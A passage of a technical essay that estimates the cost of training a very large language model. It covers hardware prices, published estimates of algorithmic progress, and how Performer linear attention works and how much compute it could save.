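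It is hard to know how long this will last. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly for several years' supply of memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026). Those orders should eventually allow more chips to reach the market, but they also show that Nvidia expects memory to remain scarce. Lohn and Musser warned in 2022 that the price of computation might rise if demand outgrew supply. Finnveden's forecast does not account for that possibility, since he considered only steady rates of price decline.

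Because of the shortage, how much of Finnveden's allowance for cheaper hardware has materialized depends on whether a developer owns or rents its chips. At Cotra's rate, computation should have become about five times cheaper between December 2020 and late 2026. For an owner who bought H100s at 2025 prices, it is 3.4 to 4.7 times cheaper than Finnveden's starting price, slightly less than Cotra's rate implies. For someone who rents them at the October 2026 transaction price, it is only 1.9 to 2.6 times cheaper. These reductions lower Finnveden's estimate of $10 to 100 billion, which already includes the software gains, to roughly $2 to 30 billion for the owner and $4 to 50 billion for the renter.

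He allowed up to ten years for the full factor of ten, so four years remain. To reach it by the end of 2030, the owner's costs would have to fall by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 every year, which is slower than the improvement Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. The renter's costs would have to fall by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 every year, which is about as fast as the measured improvement, and the decline would have to start immediately, after a year of rising rents.

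## How algorithmic progress changes the estimate

Besides cheaper hardware, the cost formula accounts for better training methods through G, the compute-equivalent gain. Finnveden wouldn't have been surprised by a gain of 10 to 100 within five years. A gain of 10 would mean that the required compute halves every 18 months, and a gain of 100 every 9 months. Researchers have since tried to measure the rate, and their central estimates range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 60 a year.

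### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

So far G has been a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define compute-equivalent gain more exactly, as a function of compute. Take an older training method A and a newer method B, where "method" covers everything except the amount of compute: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the split between parameters and text, and so on. The gain f(C) is the number that satisfies

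$$\text{performance of B with } \frac{C}{f(C)} \text{ FLOP} = \text{performance of A with } C \text{ FLOP}$$

If A needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and B needs 2 × 10²³, then f(10²⁴) is 5. With this function, the cost formula becomes

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C \times d}{f(C) \times P}$$

Here d is the penalty for having to use worse text, which Finnveden put at up to 10. The net gain G is f(C)/d. Method A is the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and method B is the best one available at the time of the run. C is Finnveden's likely range of 3.2 × 10²⁸ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

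Nobody has measured f at anywhere near that much compute. Researchers measure it on far smaller models, often against methods older than GPT-3's. Anyone who uses their results in the formula assumes that neither difference affects f.

### A halving every eight months

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They didn't retrain old models. Instead they collected results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, and found 231 models with a known size, amount of training text and date. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more effective every year:

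$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods make parameters and tokens more effective. A model from 2023 therefore has the same loss as a larger model from 2013 trained on more text. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 20 months and tokens every 14 months, the required compute would halve about every 8 months.

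Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best variants gives 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

If the required compute halves every 8 months (rounded, with a range of 5 to 14), five years of progress reduces it by a factor of about 180, with a range of roughly 20 to 4,000. (The unrounded 8.4 months gives 140.) The central estimate is a little above the top of Finnveden's range, and the low end of 20 is inside it. A factor of 180 would reduce his cost estimate from between $100 billion and $1 trillion to between $0.6 billion and $5.6 billion, even if hardware got no cheaper. If the full tenfold data penalty applied, the cost would be $6 billion to $56 billion.

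The 180-fold estimate may be too high. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no gain that large. Developers also adopted better methods while they were buying more compute, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

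The formula also keeps the exponents α and β constant over time, so the gain from better methods is the same for small and large models. Some variants let the exponents change, and they predicted the held-out models almost as well. The data therefore don't show whether better methods help large models more than small ones, which is the most important thing to know when forecasting the cost of a very large model.

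### Looking for the gain in experiments

If methods improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to find the individual improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

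| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer | Normalising them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU function in the feed-forward part | GeLU function | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

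These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When the researchers undid four of the changes made since 2017 at once, the older model needed 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The measured total gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

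Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components designed for each other work badly with older parts, just as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Replacing a single component would then overstate its value. Measuring with individual training runs gives totals of 2.7 and 5.9 instead of 1.33 and 7.9, but the combined gain is still smaller than the product. Multiplying a published saving from efficient attention by those from other improvements risks the same overestimate.

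Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took values for them from other research. They used a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model's parameters for each token, about 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the statistical estimate of 22,000.

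### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by asking whether the gain changes with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each. For the modern transformer it falls as C^−0.093, and for the LSTM only as C^−0.067. Write a for the transformer's exponent and b for the LSTM's. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

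$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - b/a} = C^{0.28}$$

where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the gain grew from 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. By contrast, the modern transformer and an imitation of the 2017 version had almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from later components as constant.

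They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical for 2023. At that scale, replacing an LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's split between parameters and text gives a gain of 352. Changing to the Chinchilla split adds a factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale add another factor of 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012, which is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000.

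Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and each change can be assigned a share of the logarithm of the total gain. Moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72%, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. Small models benefited much less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade of progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

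The 352 figure is sensitive to small changes in slope, though, because it extends a trend from tiny models over several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves pinned to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 2024 statistical study estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, but its formula gave transformers and older networks the same exponents, so it could not have detected an advantage that comes from a difference in exponents.

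### The right reference for GPT-N

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but with no new inventions. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

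Finnveden's forecast uses GPT-3 as its reference. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold gain over LSTMs cannot lower his estimate. Of the total 3,360-fold gain, only a factor of 3.7 × 2.6, or a little under 10, is left for a developer who starts from an early transformer with Kaplan's split. This excludes better data and tokenisation, whose effects the team considered too uncertain to include. A gain of that size by 2023 is still consistent with Finnveden's guess, but it is less than half the 23-fold gain that would result from halving every 8 months for three years.

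At GPT-N's scale, the compute saved by the Chinchilla split depends heavily on which split it replaces. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, replacing Kaplan's split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 2,000 at 3.2 × 10²⁸. Finnveden used his own rule instead of Kaplan's split, and at 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP it gives about 130 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. By the published Chinchilla formula, a better split would reach the same reducible loss as Finnveden's with about 17 times less compute. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving is only a factor of about 3. In both cases the better split needs four to six times as much text, which would make the data shortage worse.

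The measured gain also depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem for image recognition, where an earlier study had found a 44-fold gain at the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. Old methods soon reach an easy target when given more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but they might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard one, so better methods then seem to explain nearly all the progress. Near-maximum benchmark scores are close to the hardest possible target. If GPT-3's method could never reach them, the gain from a method that can would be infinite, and the cost formula would no longer be useful.

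### The faster estimates of 2025

Finnveden's target is a benchmark score, whereas the estimates above mostly concern loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress in benchmark performance directly. Single benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each language model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, and predicts the score from the difference. They then related capability to training compute:

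$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

The constant k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ only in scale. The researchers had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using each family's k separately gives central estimates of 5 for the first Llama models, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because those models improved less with compute, which leaves more of the industry's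 progress to be explained by better methods. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability. By this measure, the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

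| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to LSTMs, reconstructed for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |

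Part of the difference comes from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Only the two higher estimates include its effects. In the 2025 benchmark study, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that equates the change to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models cost more to use because they write much more text for each answer. Finnveden priced training and use separately, so in that analysis some of this gain only moves costs from training to use.

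The estimate also depends on which models are included. A line through the most efficient models at each date rises faster than a line through the most capable ones, since the most capable model is rarely the most efficient. When the 2025 benchmark study used the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability, its central estimate rose from 6 to 9 a year. Developers who are catching up can also train a small model on the output of a larger one. The larger model's training compute isn't counted in the small model's total, so the study left out models trained this way. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers had more time to prepare them for popular benchmarks.

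Catch-up progress, the rate at which a capability becomes cheaper once a model has it, is also a poor guide to the cost of reaching that capability first. In 2020, no model had near-maximum scores on Finnveden's benchmarks, so the first developer to reach them had no one to copy.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The first is the 2024 statistical study, the second is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the third divides the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices. These quantities are so different that the match may well be a coincidence.

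Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better methods. In that case, Finnveden was wrong to expect data to raise the cost, at least for models of today's size. But developers improve their data largely by discarding bad text, which gets harder as models need more text. A model at the low end of Finnveden's range needs tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, so it might not get the gains that come from filtering.

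### Retraining GPT-2

A more direct way to measure progress is to train a new model to an old model's test score and compare the costs. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, did this for GPT-2 in January 2026. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he estimates that OpenAI's original 2019 run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. A model trained with nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project, reached a slightly higher score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

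That figure combines hardware and software, but the two can be roughly separated using earlier numbers. At the price Lohn and Musser used, a TPU v3 at full speed provides 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the $3 an hour Karpathy paid, an H100, also at full speed, provides 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Cheaper hardware therefore explains a factor of about 6, which leaves a little over 90. That is a factor of 1.9 a year, so the required compute halved about every 13 months. Part of that remaining factor may come from better utilisation. If OpenAI's run achieved half the utilisation of Karpathy's, for example, better methods and data contributed a factor of about 47.

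Even a factor of 47 is more than the ablations imply. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so only later improvements count, and multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 1.33 for later components by their allowances for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenisation gives only about 13. But CORE measures answers to test questions, and choosing better training text may improve those answers more than it improves the loss. Karpathy could also use methods developed after 2023, when the ablation study ends.

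### Matching GPT-3's scores

The same test has since provided a comparison with GPT-3's family, which is closer to Finnveden's starting point. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) looked for architecture changes that help more as scale increases. Their best design starts training with fewer layers and adds more partway through, by copying a block of trained layers and training the copies separately. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and can't use its full depth until later. Between blocks, the design also rescales the running list of numbers for each token and adds back an earlier version of it, which keeps the deeper layers useful.

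They tuned this design and a standard transformer separately and trained both at a range of sizes. The new design needed 1.30 times less compute than the standard transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 times less at 10²⁰. When they used the standard transformer's settings for a simpler version of the design, that version's growing advantage disappeared. This may explain why earlier studies found that architecture hardly affects the exponent.

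Chen and colleagues predicted how much compute each design would need to match the CORE scores of GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A standard transformer would need 2.5 times as much compute as the new design at the lowest of these scores and 3.5 times as much at the highest. Both designs use modern training data and settings, so these ratios measure only the gain from the new architecture, not the total progress since 2020.

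To estimate the total reduction in compute, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (0.3865 against 0.3852). Training it took 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 19 times less than the 2.31 × 10²² for the older model. Dividing that factor by 2.5 to 3.5 for the architecture leaves a factor of 5 to 8 for better data and everything else. They call the comparison indicative because the two models were trained on different text and the GPT-3 score is itself an estimate.

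A factor of 19 in a little over six years means the required compute halved about every 18 months, which is at the slow end of Finnveden's guess. One reason may be that this version of GPT-3 had 23 training tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, so dividing compute better between parameters and tokens could save little. A large company might also have needed less compute than Chen and colleagues did. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the fastest estimates if one extends them over several years. If the required compute fell 16-fold each year, five years of progress would have cut the compute for this score to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Chen and colleagues used more than 50,000 times that.

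Their fitted curves predict that the new architecture's advantage in loss will grow from 1.8 at the compute of the 7.4-billion-parameter run to 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 4 at 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which alone would lower the bottom of Finnveden's likely range from about $130 billion to $33 billion. That would extrapolate the trend more than seven orders of magnitude in compute beyond their largest run.

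## How the Performer works and how much compute it can save

The Performer can need substantially less compute than a classical transformer, as the reader who asked about it expected, only if the computation it replaces makes up a large share of the total. That share is tiny in a model like GPT-3, but it grows with the length of the text that the model processes at once.

### Standard attention

A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In every layer, attention starts by multiplying each token's list by three matrices of learned parameters. This gives the token three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much weight one token gives to another, and values carry the information that passes between them. For each token, the layer then goes through four steps:

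1. It computes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high dot product means that the two tokens match well.
2. It divides each dot product by √d, so that wide models don't get extreme results, and exponentiates it, which makes it positive.
3. It divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that the weights add up to 1.
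4. It averages the values of all the tokens, using these weights.

If we include the division by √d in the query, the output for token i is

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values.

A text of n tokens has n queries and n keys, so there are n² pairs. For each pair, the dot product takes about 2d operations and adding the value to the average takes another 2d, so all the pairs together take about 4n²d. GPT-3 processes 2,048 tokens at once, which makes 4.2 million pairs. With 128,000 tokens there would be 16 billion. Real models split the d numbers among several attention "heads", but the total number of operations is the same.

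A straightforward program also stores all n² weights. Memory limits training more than it limits later use, because training also has to compute how to adjust the parameters (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Transformers*).

### Changing the order of multiplication

The n² weights would be unnecessary without the exponential. Suppose that the weight between two tokens were a plain dot product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a query or key into a list of r numbers, called features. The query could then move outside the sum:

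$$\sum_j \big(\varphi(q_i) \cdot \varphi(k_j)\big)\, v_j = \varphi(q_i) \cdot \sum_j \varphi(k_j)\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is the same for every query, so the layer can compute it once and reuse it. In matrix form, the layer computes Q′(K′ᵀV) instead of (Q′K′ᵀ)V, where Q′ and K′ hold the features of all queries and keys. This gives the same result without forming the n × n matrix of weights. It reduces the compute from order n²d to order nrd, which is a large saving if r is much smaller than n.

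Here is an example with three tokens, two features and values that are single numbers:

| Token | Features of the key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 10 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 20 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | 30 |

Suppose the third token's query has the features (2, 1). In the usual order, we first compute its weight for each token: 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and 2×2 + 1×5 = 9. The weights add up to 20, so the output is (4×10 + 7×20 + 9×30) / 20, or 22.5.

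In the other order, we first multiply each key's features by the token's value and add up the results, which gives (130, 190). We also add up the features themselves, which gives (6, 8). We then need only these two totals to compute the query's result, which is (2×130 + 1×190) / (2×6 + 1×8) = 450/20, again 22.5. We could use the same two totals for any other query, however many tokens there were.

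### Why the features are random and positive

No short list of features reproduces the exponential exactly. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, approximate it with random numbers, using the identity

$$e^{\,q \cdot k} = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[e^{\,\omega \cdot q - |q|^2/2} \times e^{\,\omega \cdot k - |k|^2/2}\right]$$

Here ω is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and 𝔼 means the average over draws of ω. The identity holds because the average of e^(ω·z) is e^(|z|²/2). If z is q + k, the exponent |z|²/2 is |q|²/2 + |k|²/2 + q·k, and removing the first two terms leaves the dot product.

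One factor depends only on the query and the other only on the key, as the reordering requires. Each of the r random directions supplies one feature, and the suitably scaled dot product of two feature lists is an average of r estimates. The result is correct on average for any r, and a larger r makes it more accurate but requires more compute. The Performer uses 256 features by default.

An older method uses sines and cosines as features. It also gives the right weight on average, but individual estimates can be negative. Step 3 divides by the sum of the weights, so the output is meaningless if errors bring this sum near or below zero. Choromanski and colleagues found that such errors can make training unstable or stop it. The Performer's features are exponentials, so they can't produce a negative weight.

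Positive features are also much more accurate where weights are small. The table below gives root-mean-square errors, calculated with the error formulas in the Performer paper for illustrative queries and keys of length 2 and 256 independent random directions. The weights are those before step 3.

| Angle between query and key | True weight | Error with positive features | Error with sines and cosines |
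|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 0.031 | 0.003 | 2.4 |
| 120° | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 60° | 7.4 | 190 | 2.4 |

With sines and cosines, the error in the first row is nearly 80 times the true weight. This matters because most tokens in a text are only weakly related to one another, so many of the true weights are close to zero.

The last row shows that positive features can have a huge error when the weight is large, even though they are correct on average. Rare, very large samples cause most of this error, and a typical draw would underestimate the weight. The errors shrink quickly for shorter queries and keys. Choromanski and colleagues also describe a variant in which all random directions have the same length, which limits the largest samples.

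### What orthogonality adds

Two random directions chosen independently sometimes point almost the same way, and the second then adds little information. The Performer avoids this by making the directions perpendicular (orthogonal) to one another. Each direction is still equally likely to point anywhere, so the estimate remains correct on average, but together the directions cover the space more evenly. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d orthogonal directions, so a model that needs more can use several groups, with the directions orthogonal within each group.

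Choromanski and colleagues prove that orthogonal directions reduce the mean squared error of positive features in any number of dimensions. The guaranteed reduction is roughly proportional to 2/(d + 2), so it is small for wide heads. In their measurements, with 4,096 tokens and 16 dimensions, orthogonal directions gave lower errors than independent ones. Making the directions orthogonal also takes little compute, since the program only does it when it draws new directions. The program should draw new directions from time to time during training, because otherwise a model could be left with a set that approximates attention poorly.

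They also prove that the number of directions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the text. Otherwise, r might have to grow with n, and the saving could disappear. The proof covers orthogonal sines and cosines, and only the weights before step 3, which is the step where negative values do the most damage. The required number of directions also rises exponentially with the squared length of the queries and keys, so the guarantee is useful only if the queries and keys stay short. The guarantee applies to a single attention computation, but a model has many layers, and small errors can grow from one layer to the next.

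### Models that read from left to right

GPT-style models predict the next token, so a token must not use information from later ones. Standard attention ensures this by setting the weights of later tokens to zero. The Performer never computes individual weights, so it can't do this. If token 2 used the totals from the example above, its output would include the value of token 3.

The solution is to keep a running total, or prefix sum, and give each token the total up to its own position:

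| Up to token | Total of features times values | Total of features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 20) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (70, 40) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (130, 190) | (6, 8) |

If token 2's query has features (1, 2), the token's output is (1×70 + 2×40) / (1×4 + 2×3) = 15. Using the totals in the last row would have given 23.2.

This takes about as many operations as before, but they are harder to run quickly. A program can go through the text one token at a time and keep only the current total, which takes little memory. But each step then has to wait for the previous one, and AI chips are fast because they do thousands of operations simultaneously. Standard attention suits these chips much better, since it handles all the tokens together in a few large matrix multiplications.

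The program can also compute all the running totals in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n, but then it has to store a separate total for every token. With 256 features and heads 128 numbers wide, each total contains about 33,000 numbers, so 2,048 tokens need 67 million numbers per head. That is 16 times as many as in the matrix of attention weights that the Performer is meant to avoid. The totals take up less space than the matrix only when the sequence is longer than about 33,000 tokens.

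A Performer can therefore do fewer operations than standard attention and still take longer to train. Tay and colleagues warn in general that a model whose compute grows linearly with input length can be slower in practice than one whose compute grows quadratically. The main speed test in the Performer paper used models that read in both directions, so it doesn't show how much time a GPT-style model would save. In that test, Performers were nearly as fast as a model whose attention step only passed the values on. For left-to-right image generation, Choromanski and colleagues report up to twice the speed of the Reformer, which is another efficient design rather than standard attention.

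The memory saving has also become less valuable because programs can now compute exact attention block by block, without storing the whole matrix of weights. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 32 A100 chips with ordinary attention, ran out of memory on sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. With exact attention computed in blocks and spread across all the chips, it could train on sequences of 4 million tokens. The number of operations still grows with the square of the sequence length, so any remaining advantage of the Performer in training has to come from doing less arithmetic.

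### Attention's share of training compute

To find out how much arithmetic there is to save, we can count the operations in one layer of GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288. The table gives the forward pass for a single token:

| Part of the layer | Operations per token | For GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing queries, keys and values, and processing the output | 8d² | 1.2 billion |
| Feed-forward part | 16d² | 2.4 billion |
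| Comparing tokens and averaging values, earlier tokens only | 2nd | 0.05 billion |
| Comparing tokens and averaging values, all tokens | 4nd | 0.10 billion |

The first two rows are multiplications by learned parameters, which the 6ND rule already includes. The Performer replaces only the work in one of the last two rows, depending on how the program handles later tokens. A simple program computes all the attention weights and discards the half that belong to later tokens. A better one skips the later tokens, which halves the work because a token has on average n/2 tokens before it.

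Dividing this work by the 24d² operations in the first two rows gives

$$\frac{2nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{12d} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{4nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{6d}$$

For both kinds of operation, the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so the ratios also hold for training. The formula in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling-law paper gives a ratio of n/(12d), and the one used by Liu and colleagues gives n/(6d). Kaplan's team left the context-dependent work out of its compute estimates because its models' width, d, was much larger than n/12.

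For GPT-3, the ratio is 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or 1.4%, and it is 2.8% if the program computes all the weights. At Finnveden's price of $1.3 million for the training run, this part of attention would add $18,000 to $36,000, so eliminating it would barely reduce the cost of training GPT-3.

A real Performer would save less, because computing the features, updating the totals and applying the queries takes about 8rd operations per token in each layer. With 256 features, that adds 0.7% to the 6ND figure for GPT-3, whatever the length of the text. The saving at 2,048 tokens is therefore 0.7 or 2.1 percentage points. Below 1,024 tokens, the Performer would do more arithmetic than a program that skips later tokens.

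These are shares of the operations. Attention's share of time and money can be larger because, as Liu and colleagues note, it uses chips less efficiently than the feed-forward part does. If attention ran at half the utilisation, its share of training time would be about twice its share of operations, which for GPT-3 would still be less than 6%.

Finnveden calculated training compute as 6ND, so his range of $100 billion to $1 trillion excludes the cost of comparing tokens with each other. Efficient attention could reduce that additional cost, but it could bring the total below his estimate only indirectly, for example by allowing longer contexts that help a model learn more from each token.

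### Longer contexts

The compute savings change if developers train on longer stretches of text. The next table keeps GPT-3's width and varies only the context length. The first figure in each pair is for a program that skips later tokens.

| Context length | Attention work relative to 6ND | Largest possible saving from free attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4% or 2.8% | 1.4% or 2.7% |
| 32,000 | 22% or 43% | 18% or 30% |
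| 128,000 | 87% or 174% | 46% or 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 680% or 1,360% | 87% or 93% |

The comparisons take as much compute as everything else when n equals 12d, which is about 147,000 tokens for GPT-3, or 6d, about 74,000 tokens, if the program computes all the weights. Even if the comparisons took no compute, the context would have to be about 1.3 million tokens long, or 660,000 if the program computes all the weights, to cut the total tenfold, which is Finnveden's whole net allowance for software. That cut would apply to the higher cost of training on such long texts, not to the cost he estimated.

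The compute needed to train on a fixed amount of text grows at most in proportion to context length, because the text divides into fewer sequences as they get longer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, extending a GPT-3-sized model's context 3,072-fold, from about 4,000 to more than 12 million tokens, increases the compute for the same dataset by a factor of 163.

Developers can also reserve long contexts for part of the training. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (*CWM*, 2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model CWM with a context of 8,192 tokens for the first 8 trillion training tokens and up to 131,072 for the next 5 trillion. By the team's formula, comparisons between tokens add about 10% to the rest of the compute in the first phase. At the full context length of the second phase, they would add about 160% if every layer attended to the whole context, but three quarters of the layers attend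 only to the nearest 8,192 tokens, so they add roughly 55%. Over both phases, eliminating the compute for these comparisons would have saved at most about a fifth of the total. The actual saving would have been smaller, because many documents were shorter than the maximum and attention didn't cross between documents.

### Wider models

At a fixed context length, attention's share of the compute falls as models get wider. Each token's list of d numbers passes through matrices whose size grows with d², while comparing two tokens takes a number of operations proportional to d. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the matrix work but only doubles the comparison work.

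If a GPT-N kept GPT-3's proportions, its width would grow with the cube root of its number of parameters. Finnveden's rule gives the model at the low end of his likely range about 130 trillion parameters, so it would be about 111,000 numbers wide. The table compares it with smaller models whose widths Liu and colleagues list, including a hypothetical one with a trillion parameters. All figures assume the program skips later tokens. If it didn't, the percentages would double and the break-even lengths would halve.

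| Model | Width | Share at 2,048 tokens | Share at 32,000 tokens | Share at 128,000 tokens | Context at which attention equals the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4.2% | 65% | 260% | 49,000 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 2.1% | 33% | 130% | 98,000 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 1.4% | 22% | 87% | 147,000 |
| Hypothetical trillion-parameter model | 36,864 | 0.5% | 7% | 29% | 442,000 |
| GPT-N with 130 trillion parameters | about 111,000 | 0.15% | 2.4% | 10% | 1.3 million |

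Experiments on small models can therefore make efficient attention look much more valuable than it would be for GPT-N. With a context of 128,000 tokens, eliminating the compute used for comparisons between tokens would cut LLaMA-7B's training compute by a factor of 3.6, but GPT-N's by a factor of only 1.1. With GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, the comparisons would add about $200 million to GPT-N's training cost of $130 billion, or $400 million if the program computed all the attention weights.

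## Efficient attention in large models

An architecture lowers the cost of reaching a given performance only if it keeps its quality per FLOP as models grow. If a design does 5% less arithmetic per token but needs 10% more tokens to reach the same loss, it uses 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times the training compute of the standard design, so the run costs more. Attention's share of compute is therefore only an upper limit on what the Performer can save.

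### The Performer at increasing sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested whether new architectures keep their quality as models get larger. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, including standard transformers and Performers, each for about 524,000 steps on web text. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of the language tests GLUE, SuperGLUE (GLUE's harder successor) and SQuAD (questions about a given paragraph).

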